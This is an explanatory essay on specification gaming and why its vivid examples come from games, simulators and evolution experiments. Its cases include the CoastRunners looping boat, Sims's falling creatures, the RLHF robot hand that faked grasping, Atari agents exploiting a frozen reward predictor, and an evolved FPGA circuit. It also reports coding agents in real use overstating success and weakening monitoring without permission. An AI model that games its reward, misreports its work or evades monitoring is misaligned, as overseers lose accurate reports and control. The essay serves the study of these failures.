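# Why games, simulators and artificial evolution yield vivid specification gaming examples

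## What specification gaming is and why its best-known examples come from simulation

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies an objective as written without achieving the result its designers intended. This definition follows *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an essay by researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind. In its everyday example, a teacher rewards correct homework answers, hoping that students will learn the material, but a student gets the reward by copying a classmate's answers and learns nothing. The essay also describes a robot arm that was meant to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. Stacking the blocks is fairly hard, and the arm instead learned to raise the bottom face by flipping the red block over.

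Both examples involve a proxy, a measurable quantity that somebody optimizes in place of what they really want. The optimizer is the process that searches for high-scoring behaviour, and an exploit is a way of scoring well that the designers did not intend, such as copying or flipping. Rudner and Toner (2021) explain in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers, that proxies are hard to avoid because the usual machine learning methods require designers to state an objective mathematically, and for most tasks the mathematical version leaves things out. Someone who wants a robot to move a mug without breaking anything might reward it for keeping its distance from other objects and penalize it for slowness. Rudner and Toner call the designer's intended goal the ideal specification, the written objective the design specification, and the system's actual behaviour the revealed specification.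 In specification gaming, the behaviour satisfies the design specification but not the ideal one.

Many researchers call specification gaming "reward hacking". Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, treat the two terms as near-synonyms and count an action as gaming if it scores highly on an evaluation function but developers or users did not intend it. They note that some people reserve "reward hacking" for what happens during training. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling cases into a single rate, because the term covers several distinct mechanisms, including fooling a learned reward (one computed by a model trained on human judgements) and tampering with the environment in which a program runs.

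### Two ways of searching for a high score

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, a rule called the policy picks an action, and the environment responds. The reward function turns what the agent does into a number. In the standard formulation, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, the aim is a policy π that makes the expected total of those numbers as large as possible:

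$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here s₀ is the starting state, R is the reward function, and sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t. Training gradually shifts the policy towards actions that have raised the total reward. To find those actions, the agent has to try some whose reward it does not yet know, which is called exploration. The designer's intention enters the formula only through R. If flipping a block earns reward and is easier to discover by chance than stacking, training will strengthen flipping, and this is not an error as far as the formula is concerned. Krakovna and colleagues make the same point, noting that an agent that finds a loophole is good news for someone testing whether a learning algorithm can maximize a reward. They add that a better algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would have missed.

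Artificial evolution works on a population of candidates, which might be programs, robot bodies or controller settings, and scores each one with a fitness function. For a walking robot, this might be the distance covered before it falls. High scorers leave more copies, with small random changes, and the cycle repeats over many generations. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of first-hand anecdotes from the field, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) observe that exploiting a loophole in the score is often easier than achieving the outcome the researcher intended. In one case, researchers gave GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, a buggy sorting program and tests that checked whether its output was in order. The evolved repair always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because it contained nothing out of order.

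### The puzzle and a proposed explanation

Collections of such cases draw overwhelmingly on games, simulators and evolution experiments. In September 2023 Rose Hadshar, who was gathering evidence on AI risk claims with the research group AI Impacts, asked readers of an online forum for better examples in a post titled *Strongest real-world examples supporting AI risk claims?* She observed that almost all the examples in existing collections came from demonstrations or toy environments. Incident databases, which are public collections of reports of harm or near-harm from AI systems in use, had plenty of real-world material, but it was hard to connect to any particular kind of failure. Hadshar searched a list of specification gaming examples and found one plausible candidate. Somebody had attached a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, rewarding speed and discouraging contact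 with the bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards because the back had no bumpers. "I guess this counts as real-world?" Hadshar wrote. She also found two stories about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, but could not see what either had to do with specification gaming.

This is odd, because proxies are common outside the laboratory. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists some that developers of language models now rely on, such as user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing tests as a proxy for working code. If optimizing a proxy produces gaming, systems in use should regularly produce examples. The number of examples has grown since Hadshar asked. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note many publicized examples from reasoning models since late 2024, although a good share of those also come from training runs and test environments.

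One explanation is that four features of simulated settings make gaming easy to see: an explicit reward, free exploration, easy repetition and visibly absurd exploits. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) gives the most useful account of how systems in use differ, listing nine obstacles to moving reinforcement learning out of the laboratory. Because the paper was not about gaming, its list is fairer evidence here than one drawn up to support the explanation.

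In a game or simulator the reward is explicit. The experimenter wrote it, often in a line or two, and anyone can compare it with the intended task. Researchers can also express the intention as a number. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put language models into small text-based worlds with a reward that the model observes and a hidden score for the safety objective, so the gap between the two can be measured. Owners of working systems often lack a clear picture of what they want to optimize, according to Dulac-Arnold and colleagues. The reward is usually a balance of several goals, such as speed and energy use, and training on one metric tends to reveal others that somebody also needs to protect. Without a settled intention, people can disagree about whether a behavior is an exploit or an acceptable trade-off. Working systems can have explicit rewards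 too. A social media company that trains its recommendation model on user engagement has an explicit proxy, but it may not have an equally explicit statement of what engagement was supposed to stand for.

Exploration is harmless in a simulator, where a robot can fall over a million times as it learns. Because a real robot can break itself or its surroundings, it has to behave acceptably while it is still learning, and developers often train a new controller only on logs from the old one. Those logs may cover very little of what the system could do, and the optimizer will probably never find an exploit that lies outside them. Safe exploration therefore affects how much gaming occurs as well as how much of it people see, which counts against an explanation based purely on visibility.

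Simulated runs are easy to repeat for similar reasons. Physics simulators often run much faster than real time, as Lehman and colleagues point out, and a laboratory can run hundreds or thousands of copies at once. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe systems of which only one instance exists, where decisions may be an hour or several months apart, and where the reward for an advertisement or a drug therapy can take months to arrive. More runs make a rare exploit much more likely to turn up. If a single run has chance p of finding an exploit, and runs are independent, the chance that at least one of k runs finds it is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With a hypothetical p of one in a thousand, ten runs give about a 1% chance and a thousand runs about 63%. A researcher who sees a strange score can also repeat the run and watch what happens. But plenty of systems in use also repeat their tasks often. A recommender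 system answers requests within milliseconds, all day, so ease of repetition distinguishes simulators from factories and clinics much better than from websites.

Some examples are memorable because the results are absurd. Lehman and colleagues report an evolved lens system that met its formal specification but contained a lens more than 20 metres thick. In another project, physicists supplied a model of the forces between carbon atoms and asked for low-energy arrangements, and the search put every atom at the same point in space. Experts leave some of what they know out of the fitness function, so the search returns solutions they would have thought too ridiculous to rule out. Someone still has to recognise that a result is absurd. When one group evolved maps of underground rock from the echoes of explosions, the high scores delighted the experimenters until an expert in seismic data saw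 that the maps showed chaotic piles of rock that no geologist would accept.

Failures in working systems tend to look ordinary. Rudner and Toner describe a tool that Amazon built to rate job applicants from one to five stars, trained on the résumés of people the company had already hired. It learned to mark down phrases such as "women's chess club captain", and engineers on the project took several months to discover this. It is arguable whether this was specification gaming in the strict sense or just a badly chosen proxy, but it shows how hard such failures can be to notice, since no single rating looked unusual. Rudner and Toner also say that the simplest problems, such as a simulated robot exploiting a simulator bug, usually become obvious well before deployment, whereas subtler ones may show only over long periods or at large scale. If so, developers fix the conspicuous exploits before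 release, and those that reach users tend to be less funny or strange.

### From an occurrence to a record

For an example of specification gaming to be published, the gaming has to occur, someone has to notice it, and someone has to record it where other people can find it. A shortage of recorded cases could arise at any of these steps.

Epidemiologists face the same problem with infections and have a standard way of handling it. Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets*, describe a pyramid with all infections at the base and officially reported cases at the tip. In their illustration 90% of infections cause symptoms, 60% of people with symptoms seek care, and 55% of those who seek care end up in the official count. Multiplying the three gives about 30%, so 1,000 reported cases stand for roughly 3,400 infections.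 The same reasoning applied to specification gaming gives

expected recorded cases = systems × chance of gaming × chance of noticing × chance of recording

where each chance is conditional on the step before it: the chance of noticing means the chance that someone notices gaming that has in fact occurred.

Epidemiologists can estimate their percentages by testing people in the community who never saw a doctor. The nearest equivalent for AI is to read the logs of systems in use without waiting for a complaint. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. In the public part of that data, 1.8% of sessions contained severe cases of agents overstating their success, and 1.9% contained severe cases of agents weakening review or monitoring without permission. Not every such session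 is specification gaming, and the study used a language model as the judge. Still, the cases came from ordinary work, and Transluce found them by looking for them. Recording is also unreliable, even in laboratories. Most of the stories that Lehman and colleagues gathered had previously spread only by word of mouth, partly because researchers saw them as a nuisance rather than as results.

As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 simulated systems and 1,000 deployed ones, and gaming occurs in 10% of each, giving 100 cases per group. Suppose also that the chance of noticing a case is 0.9 in simulation and 0.05 in deployment, and the chance of recording it is 0.1 in simulation and 0.02 in deployment.

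| | Simulation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of gaming | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Chance of noticing | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Chance of recording | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Expected recorded cases | 9 | 0.1 |

For the same amount of gaming, simulation yields 90 times as many recorded cases as deployment. Gaming in simulation is 18 times as likely to be noticed and, once noticed, 5 times as likely to be recorded. Neither factor seems extreme on its own. A reader who knew only the records would wrongly conclude that deployed systems hardly ever game their objectives.

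All of these figures are made up, so the example shows only that the explanation could work. Other made-up figures give the same counts for a different reason. If the chance of noticing gaming is 0.9 and the chance of recording it is 0.1 in both settings, but the gaming rate in deployment is about 0.11% instead of 10%, the expected counts are again 9 and 0.1. In this case, gaming really is rare in deployed systems, perhaps because their optimizers have so little room to explore. We can't tell which explanation is right by counting published examples. Individual cases might help, especially those that have some of the four features but lack others.

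## CoastRunners: a racing game with its score in plain view

The best-known case with all four features comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. In 2016 the AI laboratory OpenAI was training reinforcement learning agents on browser games, including CoastRunners, using its own software, Universe. Most players take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explained in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) that the researchers assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, so they included the game in an internal benchmark of how well agents played racing games.

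The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It still scored more than it could have by completing the course normally, and on average 20% more than human players.

In Wiblin's *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), a podcast interview, Amodei said that the targets also gave the boat a burst of speed. He called looping "the correct solution" because it earned the most points. OpenAI had not written the scoring rule and could not change it. Whoever wrote it presumably had human players in mind, who know what a race is for and can treat the targets as a bonus.

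### Why going in circles wins

The earlier formula for total reward added up rewards over a fixed number of steps. Many agents instead maximize a discounted sum, in which a reward t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37% of the same reward now. Discounting makes an agent favour earlier rewards and keeps the total finite even if a run never ends. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used γ = 0.99 for agents that played Atari games.

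Suppose the boat collects a reward r now and the same reward again every k steps, for ever. Each payment is worth γᵏ times the one before, so the total is a geometric series:

$$r + r\gamma^k + r\gamma^{2k} + \dots = \frac{r}{1-\gamma^k}$$

With r = 1, k = 10 and γ = 0.99, this comes to about 10.5, so the agent does better by looping than by taking any route to the finish worth less than that. These numbers are only illustrative, because OpenAI's post gives neither the spacing of the targets nor the discount factor.

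Suppose a race takes 200 steps and gives no reward at the finish line. The table compares the loop with two versions of this race, for two discount factors.

| | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Loop: a target every 10 steps, for ever | 10.5 | 100.5 |
| Race: a target every 10 steps, for 200 steps | 9.1 | 18.2 |
| Race: a target every 8 steps, for 200 steps | 11.2 | 22.7 |

In the first race the boat collects targets as fast as it would in the lagoon, and racing is worth less than looping only because the race ends. A prize for finishing would have to be worth at least 10.5 at the finishing line to match what the boat would get by looping from then on. In the second race the targets are closer together, and racing is worth more than looping when γ = 0.99. But raising γ to 0.999, which makes the agent care more about the distant future, makes looping worth far more again. So an agent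 that plans further ahead can be a worse racer under the same scoring rule.

The layout of the course therefore matters as much as the rule, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes from machine learning. If items along a path reappear, an agent rewarded for picking them up can do better by staying in one place than by following the path, even though the reward looks like a reasonable way to encourage following it. They think the CoastRunners agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been placed slightly differently or there had been no lagoon. They also describe agents in the strategy game StarCraft II that researchers rewarded for damaging enemy units. When a unit had regenerating shields, the agents let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of finishing the unit off.

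There is a known way to encourage progress without paying for loops. Researchers call extra rewards on the way to a goal "shaping" rewards, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs to shaping rewards that are not "potential-based". A potential-based reward starts from a number Φ(s) for every state s, such as how far along the course the boat is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns

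$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

When a reward tracks progress, moving forward earns points and moving back loses about as many, so a boat that returns to its starting point gains nothing. The CoastRunners targets instead give points on every lap. Krakovna and colleagues describe them as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from racing to circling. "Shaping" is slightly imprecise here, because a shaping reward normally supplements a reward for the real goal, and by Amodei's account the targets were the only source of points.

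### What a readable score adds

OpenAI's researchers had both the agent's score and a video of its play, which together showed that the agent had learned the scoring rule well and that the rule was wrong. The score alone would have made CoastRunners look like a success, since the agent outscored people at a racing game. With only the video, a burning boat going the wrong way could have suggested that the agent had learned very little.

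The explicit score also made the fault easy to describe. The game awards points for hitting targets but not for progress along the course. Someone who has never trained an agent can understand this and check it by playing the game. The intention is just as easy to state, because everyone knows the goal of a boat race. For systems in use, such as recommendation models trained on engagement, the intention is often harder to state.

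The researchers knew how the game awarded points before they trained the agent, but they still expected it to race. Amodei told Wiblin that small changes to a reward can easily produce big changes in behaviour, and that someone can look at a reward, think they know what it means, and get something very different. In CoastRunners, the explicit reward was useful mainly for diagnosing the failure, not for preventing it. This helps explain why so many good examples come from games, since a failure makes a much better example when its cause can be stated in a sentence.

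Some of the credit for this example also goes to its observers, though it is hard to say how much. Amodei had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how machine learning systems can go wrong, which aimed to find small versions of long-term problems that researchers could test straight away. He had hoped to use Universe for this, for example by training an agent on one racing game and seeing how it misbehaved on another. Clark (2025) recalled in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* that Amodei reacted to the circling by saying "I love this boat". Amodei thought it explained the safety problem. A team that only wanted a good benchmark might have dropped the game and told nobody, much as researchers in artificial evolution often treated their strange results as a nuisance.

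### Rewards learned from human judgements

Clark and Amodei suggested in their post that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the agent from going in circles. Six months later, OpenAI and DeepMind published a method that replaces the written reward with one learned from human judgements. The experiments make a useful comparison with CoastRunners because they also took place in games and simulators, where agents could explore freely and repeat attempts easily.

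The method of Christiano and colleagues shows a person two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asks which is better. A neural network called the reward predictor then learns to assign rewards that fit these choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it predicts for the two clips, the model assumes that the person will prefer the first with probability

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

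If the first clip's total is higher by 1, the probability is about 73%. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the recorded choices as well as possible, while the agent learns to maximize the predicted reward. This method suits goals that people recognize easily but struggle to write down. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to backflip from about 900 judgements, which took a person less than an hour to give. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the same task and got a less elegant flip.

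The same post describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, the hand moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The agent need not have planned to deceive anyone. If a judge cannot tell how far away the object is, a hand in front of it looks like a successful grasp. The judge prefers that clip, the predictor learns to reward what it shows, and training strengthens the behaviour. In the tasks that Christiano and colleagues do report in detail, the instructions told judges to consider only what they could see in the clip. That rule is sensible, but with a single camera, a judge who follows it can still mistake something that looks like a grasp for a real one.

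OpenAI does not say who noticed the false grasp or how. The reward can't have helped much, since a high predicted reward would have agreed with the judges, who were wrong in the same way. Someone needed information that the judges lacked, such as a better sense of depth. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that people could estimate distances. A simulator also stores the positions of the hand and the object, so people can check them, but someone has to suspect a problem first. With CoastRunners, a few seconds of video are enough to raise that suspicion.

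This makes the robot hand weaker evidence about explicit rewards than it first appears. Unlike the boat, it had no written reward, and its exploit didn't look absurd, at least from where the judges were looking. Either difference could explain why the failure was harder to see. The two are probably connected, because training an agent on people's approval discourages behavior that looks ridiculous to them.

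Experiments on Atari games separate the two features better. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine games without letting them see the score, and blacked out the part of the screen that displayed it. The agents learned from recordings of an expert player and from comparisons between clips. The researchers then froze the reward predictor from a successful run and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, although learning might be expected to be easier when the predictor is no longer changing. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, because the agents found loopholes in the predictor. During training, the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed.

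Ibarz and colleagues could see this because they had withheld the game score from the agent. When they plotted it next to the predicted reward, the two lines went in opposite directions, which showed the problem without anyone having to interpret the network or find the behaviour funny. Christiano and colleagues had used the hidden score in a similar way. When they trained a reward predictor only on comparisons from the start of a training run, their agent for the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

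In CoastRunners the faulty reward was the game's own score, but the Atari experiments used game scores as the standard for judging another reward. This was possible only because the researchers had decided to treat the score as the true objective, a decision that was debatable even in those experiments. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human judge penalized the character's death, whereas the game score does not. Ibarz and colleagues count this as one source of disagreement between the human-trained predictor and the "true" reward, but a person who thinks dying is bad has not clearly misunderstood the game.

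A second measure that the agent is not training on seems to make gaming easy to notice. In the boat race this was a person's understanding of what racing looks like, and in the Atari experiments it was a number that the researchers had set aside. An explicit reward is not necessary, but it makes the comparison simpler and the fault easier to describe. "The agent exploited a loophole in a neural network" is less memorable than a boat circling in a lagoon, and people learn less from it about what went wrong. Games provide a second measure with almost no extra work, whereas developers of a chatbot with a learned reward, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, have no separate, hidden score for a good conversation.

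Examples from systems with learned rewards may be scarce partly because gaming happens less often in them, and the Atari results suggest one reason. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent gaming only when they froze the reward predictor. When judges kept comparing new clips during training, they could mark down an exploit once it became common, and the predictor learned to stop rewarding it. The predicted reward still sometimes rose temporarily while the game score fell. Continuing feedback can therefore remove exploits before anyone would think of recording them. It works only for exploits that the judges recognize, so it would have done little about the robot hand before the white lines were added. The exploits that remain could be the ones that people find hardest to see.

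Nearly nine years after the boat race, Clark said there was no difference between the boat and a language model optimizing a confusing reward correlated with being helpful. This is reasonable as a claim about optimization, since in both cases training strengthens whatever earns reward. But the boat's reward is a short rule about targets, and anyone can see that the boat is not racing. A reward for helpfulness is hard to read, and people disagree about what counts as helpful. CoastRunners cannot show whether such a system games its reward less often than the boat did or only less visibly. It also cannot show how much the explicit score mattered compared with the other three features, because the game has all four. The contribution of free search is easier to judge from games such as Q\*bert, where the exploit was much harder to find.

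## Artificial evolution: virtual creatures in a simulator and circuits on a real chip

The CoastRunners agent exploited a badly chosen scoring rule in a game that otherwise worked as intended. In a physics simulator, the physics can also be wrong, which gives an optimizer more ways to score. Karl Sims ran into both problems in 1994, when he evolved virtual creatures that could walk, swim and jump.

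Each creature consisted of jointed blocks and a small neural network that turned sensor readings into forces at the joints. The body and the network evolved together. Sims typically used populations of 300, kept the best fifth of each generation, and replaced the rest with offspring that mixed or altered the survivors' genes. A hundred generations took about three hours on a parallel computer with 32 processors. His project had all four features that make gaming easy to see: he wrote the scores himself, failed creatures did no harm, he could start another run the same day, and the results were animations that anyone could watch.

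### Falling over instead of walking

On land, a creature's score was its average speed along the ground over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped the creatures would evolve limbs or snakelike movements, according to Lehman and colleagues, but they became tall and rigid and fell over instead. Some added a somersault, which carried them further.

A rough calculation shows why this worked. Suppose a uniform pole of height H metres topples about its foot. Its centre ends up H/2 metres to one side, so its average speed over ten seconds is H/20 metres per second. A 20-metre pole would score one metre per second, a gentle walking pace, with no working joints. A mutation that makes the pole taller raises the score immediately, whereas a better walk usually needs several parts of the body and the network to change together.

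Sims closed the loophole by letting each creature collapse before the test began. The simulator ran without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass had sunk as low as it would go. The mistake was in the score, which counted speed from falling as speed from walking. He did not need to correct the physics, because real poles also fall over.

### Why twitching made creatures swim faster

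The swimmers exploited an error in the simulated physics. A simulator cannot follow motion continuously, so it moves forward in small time steps. Sims's first version used Euler's method, which assumes that velocity and acceleration stay constant during each step. This worked well for ordinary movement, but errors could accumulate when parts moved faster. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

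A weight on a spring, the simplest thing that vibrates, shows where the extra energy comes from. If its position is x and its velocity is v, its acceleration is −ω²x, where ω is the frequency of the vibration (in radians per second, so one swing takes 2π/ω seconds). For a time step h, Euler's method gives

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - h\omega^2 x_n$$

The energy per unit of mass is E = ½(v² + ω²x²), and without friction it should never change. Putting the new position and velocity into this formula gives

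$$E_{n+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(v_n - h\omega^2 x_n)^2 + \omega^2 (x_n + h v_n)^2\right] = (1 + h^2\omega^2)\,E_n$$

The terms containing xv cancel, leaving the old energy multiplied by 1 + h²ω². Each step therefore adds energy that has no physical source. On a graph of ωx against v, the true motion follows a circle. Euler's method moves in a straight line along the tangent, so it always lands slightly outside the circle, and further outside when the motion is faster or the step is longer.

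The table shows how much the energy grows in one simulated second.

| Frequency ω | Step h = 0.01 s (100 steps) | Step h = 0.005 s (200 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.01 | × 1.005 |
| 5 | × 1.28 | × 1.13 |
| 10 | × 2.7 | × 1.65 |
| 20 | × 50 | × 7.3 |

At ω = 1 an experimenter would hardly notice the error. At ω = 10 the energy nearly triples every second, and at ω = 20 the simulation is close to useless. Halving the step reduces the error but doubles the computing time.

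Water resistance explains why slow swimmers would have looked normal. If drag adds −cv to the acceleration, each step multiplies the energy by 1 − hc + h²ω² on average, so energy builds up only when hω² is larger than c. With h = 0.01 and an illustrative c of 0.25, the threshold is ω = 5, below which drag removes energy faster than the error creates it. At ω = 10, the energy more than doubles every second despite the drag. Sims's creatures were much more complicated than a weight on a spring, but the same kind of error rewards the same kind of movement. A programmer who tested the simulator with gentle paddling could easily have missed the error.

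The jumpers found a separate bug in the collision code. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, the simulator threw it into the air. Sims fixed these faults, and the system he published used a more accurate method that estimated its own error and adjusted the time step. He had come to expect evolving creatures to find any energy leak, even one caused by rounding. Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* presents a video of the successful creatures that includes "bloopers" in which they cheat in unexpected ways.

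### A tenfold improvement that nobody wanted

Peter Krcah later evolved jumping creatures in a different simulator. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This mostly produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some runs produced tall towers that scored well by standing still.

Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. A motionless tower would now score almost nothing. By this measure, some very tall creatures improved on the earlier jumps nearly tenfold. When he watched them move, he saw that they were falling over rather than jumping. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. The foot contained the block that had started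 lowest, so the creature scored as if it had jumped to that height.

The scoring rule was at fault, as it was with the falling walkers. Sims had measured jumps by the height of whichever part of the creature was lowest at the time. Both of Krcah's exploits would have scored poorly under that rule, because a tower's base stays on the ground and a somersaulting creature's head comes down as its foot goes up. Sims's rule was better, but it still rewarded creatures that exploited the collision bug, because the bug really did throw the whole creature into the air.

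As in CoastRunners, the score alone looked like a success, even though Krcah had already caught one exploit. If he had run the experiment without any way to view the creatures, he might have reported the score as a record.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells in a simulator. To save computing time, the program estimated how finely it needed to simulate each robot and used longer time steps for those with fewer cells, so a robot's body affected the accuracy of its simulation. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. During the long time steps, their bottom cells could sink into the ground before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed the cells out again, which gave the robots free energy, and they vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor.

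In the spring calculation, Sims's swimmers could raise only ω because the programmer had fixed the time step h, whereas Cheney's robots could raise h by shrinking. Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, set a larger minimum body size and changed how the program chose its time step. The shortcut had probably seemed harmless because it concerned computing time, which people don't usually consider part of a robot's task.

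### Absurd to whom?

Anyone can see that a pole falling over is not walking. The lens, the carbon atoms and the underground maps mentioned earlier are harder to judge, and each requires different knowledge from the viewer.

The lens more than 20 metres thick came from work by Christian Gagné and colleagues. Its score was twice as good as those of two families of solutions that an earlier, non-evolutionary search had identified as probably optimal. Anyone who has used a camera would see the problem if told the thickness, but in the design it is just one number in a list of curvatures, glass types and distances. The method's developers thought it could also produce serious designs. In *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies*, Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues (2007) entered their results in a contest for machine designs that rival human ones. Lens designers need tight limits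 for such a search, and Botari, Bäck and colleagues (2026) include the thickness of each element among the quantities that make the space of possible lenses "tightly constrained".

The carbon search was a collaboration between William Punch and a group of physicists, who hoped to find a new structure resembling a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. Putting all the atoms at one point is absurd by basic physics. The physicists had tested their model well, but it evidently gave the wrong answer for atoms in the same place, a case that no real experiment would have produced. They asked why the algorithm had broken the laws of physics, and Punch's side asked why the physics model had not caught the problem. The physicists patched the model, but the search then found another structure that scored extremely well and broke a different law, and they ended the collaboration.

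In Lehman and colleagues' account, it took an expert to reject the underground maps. Schoenauer and Sebag's first-hand account, in *Using Domain Knowledge in Evolutionary System Identification*, makes the error sound more obvious. Marc Schoenauer had worked on the problem with oil-prospecting researchers, who wanted to know how fast sound travels through each part of the ground. The geologists recommended a score called semblance, which measures how well the reconstructed reflections line up. It required much less computation than a full simulation of the sound waves, and they considered it more robust. The search then produced layouts that, in Schoenauer and Sebag's opinion, even first-year geophysics students would have rejected, such as a layer of rock where sound travels very slowly between two where it travels very fast.

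So the necessary expertise may have been modest, but the computer scientists didn't have it. They could still tell that the score was faulty, because the echoes came from an artificial model of the ground. They knew the model's true layout, and some of the absurd layouts scored better than the true one. Someone who knows nothing about rocks can conclude from this that the score must be wrong. The hidden game scores in the Atari experiments provided a similar check. In real prospecting, nobody knows the true layout until somebody drills.

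The researchers responded by alternating two scores. The search used semblance for five to ten generations, then the more computationally intensive wave simulation for two to five, which eliminated the weird layouts. After 200 hours of computing, the best results had an average error of about 12%, and less than 5% over three-quarters of the area. Schoenauer and Sebag say that the experts' common sense would have been very difficult to write into the algorithm directly. *Evolutionary Algorithms as Fitness Function Debuggers* (Mansanne, Carrère and colleagues, 1999), a paper on the same project, is named after this use of the technique.

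How absurd specification gaming looks therefore depends partly on how it is presented. Everybody has a lifetime's experience of how bodies move, so they can easily see when a simulated creature moves absurdly. Most people have no comparable experience with the risk scores or rankings that a deployed system outputs, so they may miss a failure that would appall a specialist.

### Are these only simulator bugs?

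Someone who builds simulators might call these cases just a collection of bug reports. Real water does not give energy to a swimmer that twitches, and real floors do not throw robots upwards for sinking into them. On this view, the cases show faults in simulators but provide no evidence about systems that operate in the real world, where the physics is always right.

In 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on an aircraft carrier, and he expected it to take many generations. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied so much force that the number became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or its pilot. The solutions looked too good rather than absurd, and Feldt became suspicious because he knew the problem was hard.

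Simulator faults are also common. Taylor and Massey, in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, rebuilt Sims's system with off-the-shelf physics engines and reported deficiencies. The International Society for Artificial Life describes the wider problem, which researchers call the "reality gap", as the many unexpected differences between a simulated environment and the real one, which make it notoriously hard to transfer evolved robots out of the computer.

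But the objection doesn't cover the cases in which the simulated physics was correct. Poles fall over in reality, Krcah's somersaulting creatures would presumably gain height if someone built them, and a 20-metre lens doesn't violate the laws of optics. Correcting the simulator would not have changed these results, because the scores rewarded the wrong thing.

A more direct test is to remove the simulator. In the 1990s, a few researchers began to evolve electronic circuits on real hardware, configuring each candidate on a physical device and measuring what it did. These circuits had no simulator errors to exploit. If gaming depended on such errors, as the objection holds, it should disappear on real hardware.

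### A chip that tells two tones apart

Adrian Thompson's 1996 circuit is the best-known result of this kind. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes how he evolved it on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells can be rewired by software. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Evolution could use a 10 × 10 corner of the chip, controlled by 1,800 bits of settings.

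An engineer would normally give such a circuit a clock, or a resistor and capacitor, to measure the length of each wave, but Thompson provided neither. Each cell responds in a few nanoseconds, about a hundred thousand times faster than the waves the circuit had to time, and many people thought the task was impossible.

To test a candidate, the equipment played ten half-second tones in random order, five at each frequency, and added up the output voltage during each tone. If i_t is the total for tone t, S₁ is the set of 1 kHz tones and S₁₀ the set of 10 kHz tones, then

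$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t - k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\right|$$

The score is high when the average output differs greatly between the tones. The constants k₁ and k₂ differ by less than 1%, but their exact values mattered. When Thompson set both to 1, small measurement effects gave a slightly positive score to circuits that just connected the input to the output. The search got stuck on these useless circuits, so he adjusted the constants until such circuits scored zero. This was a minor case of specification gaming on a real chip.

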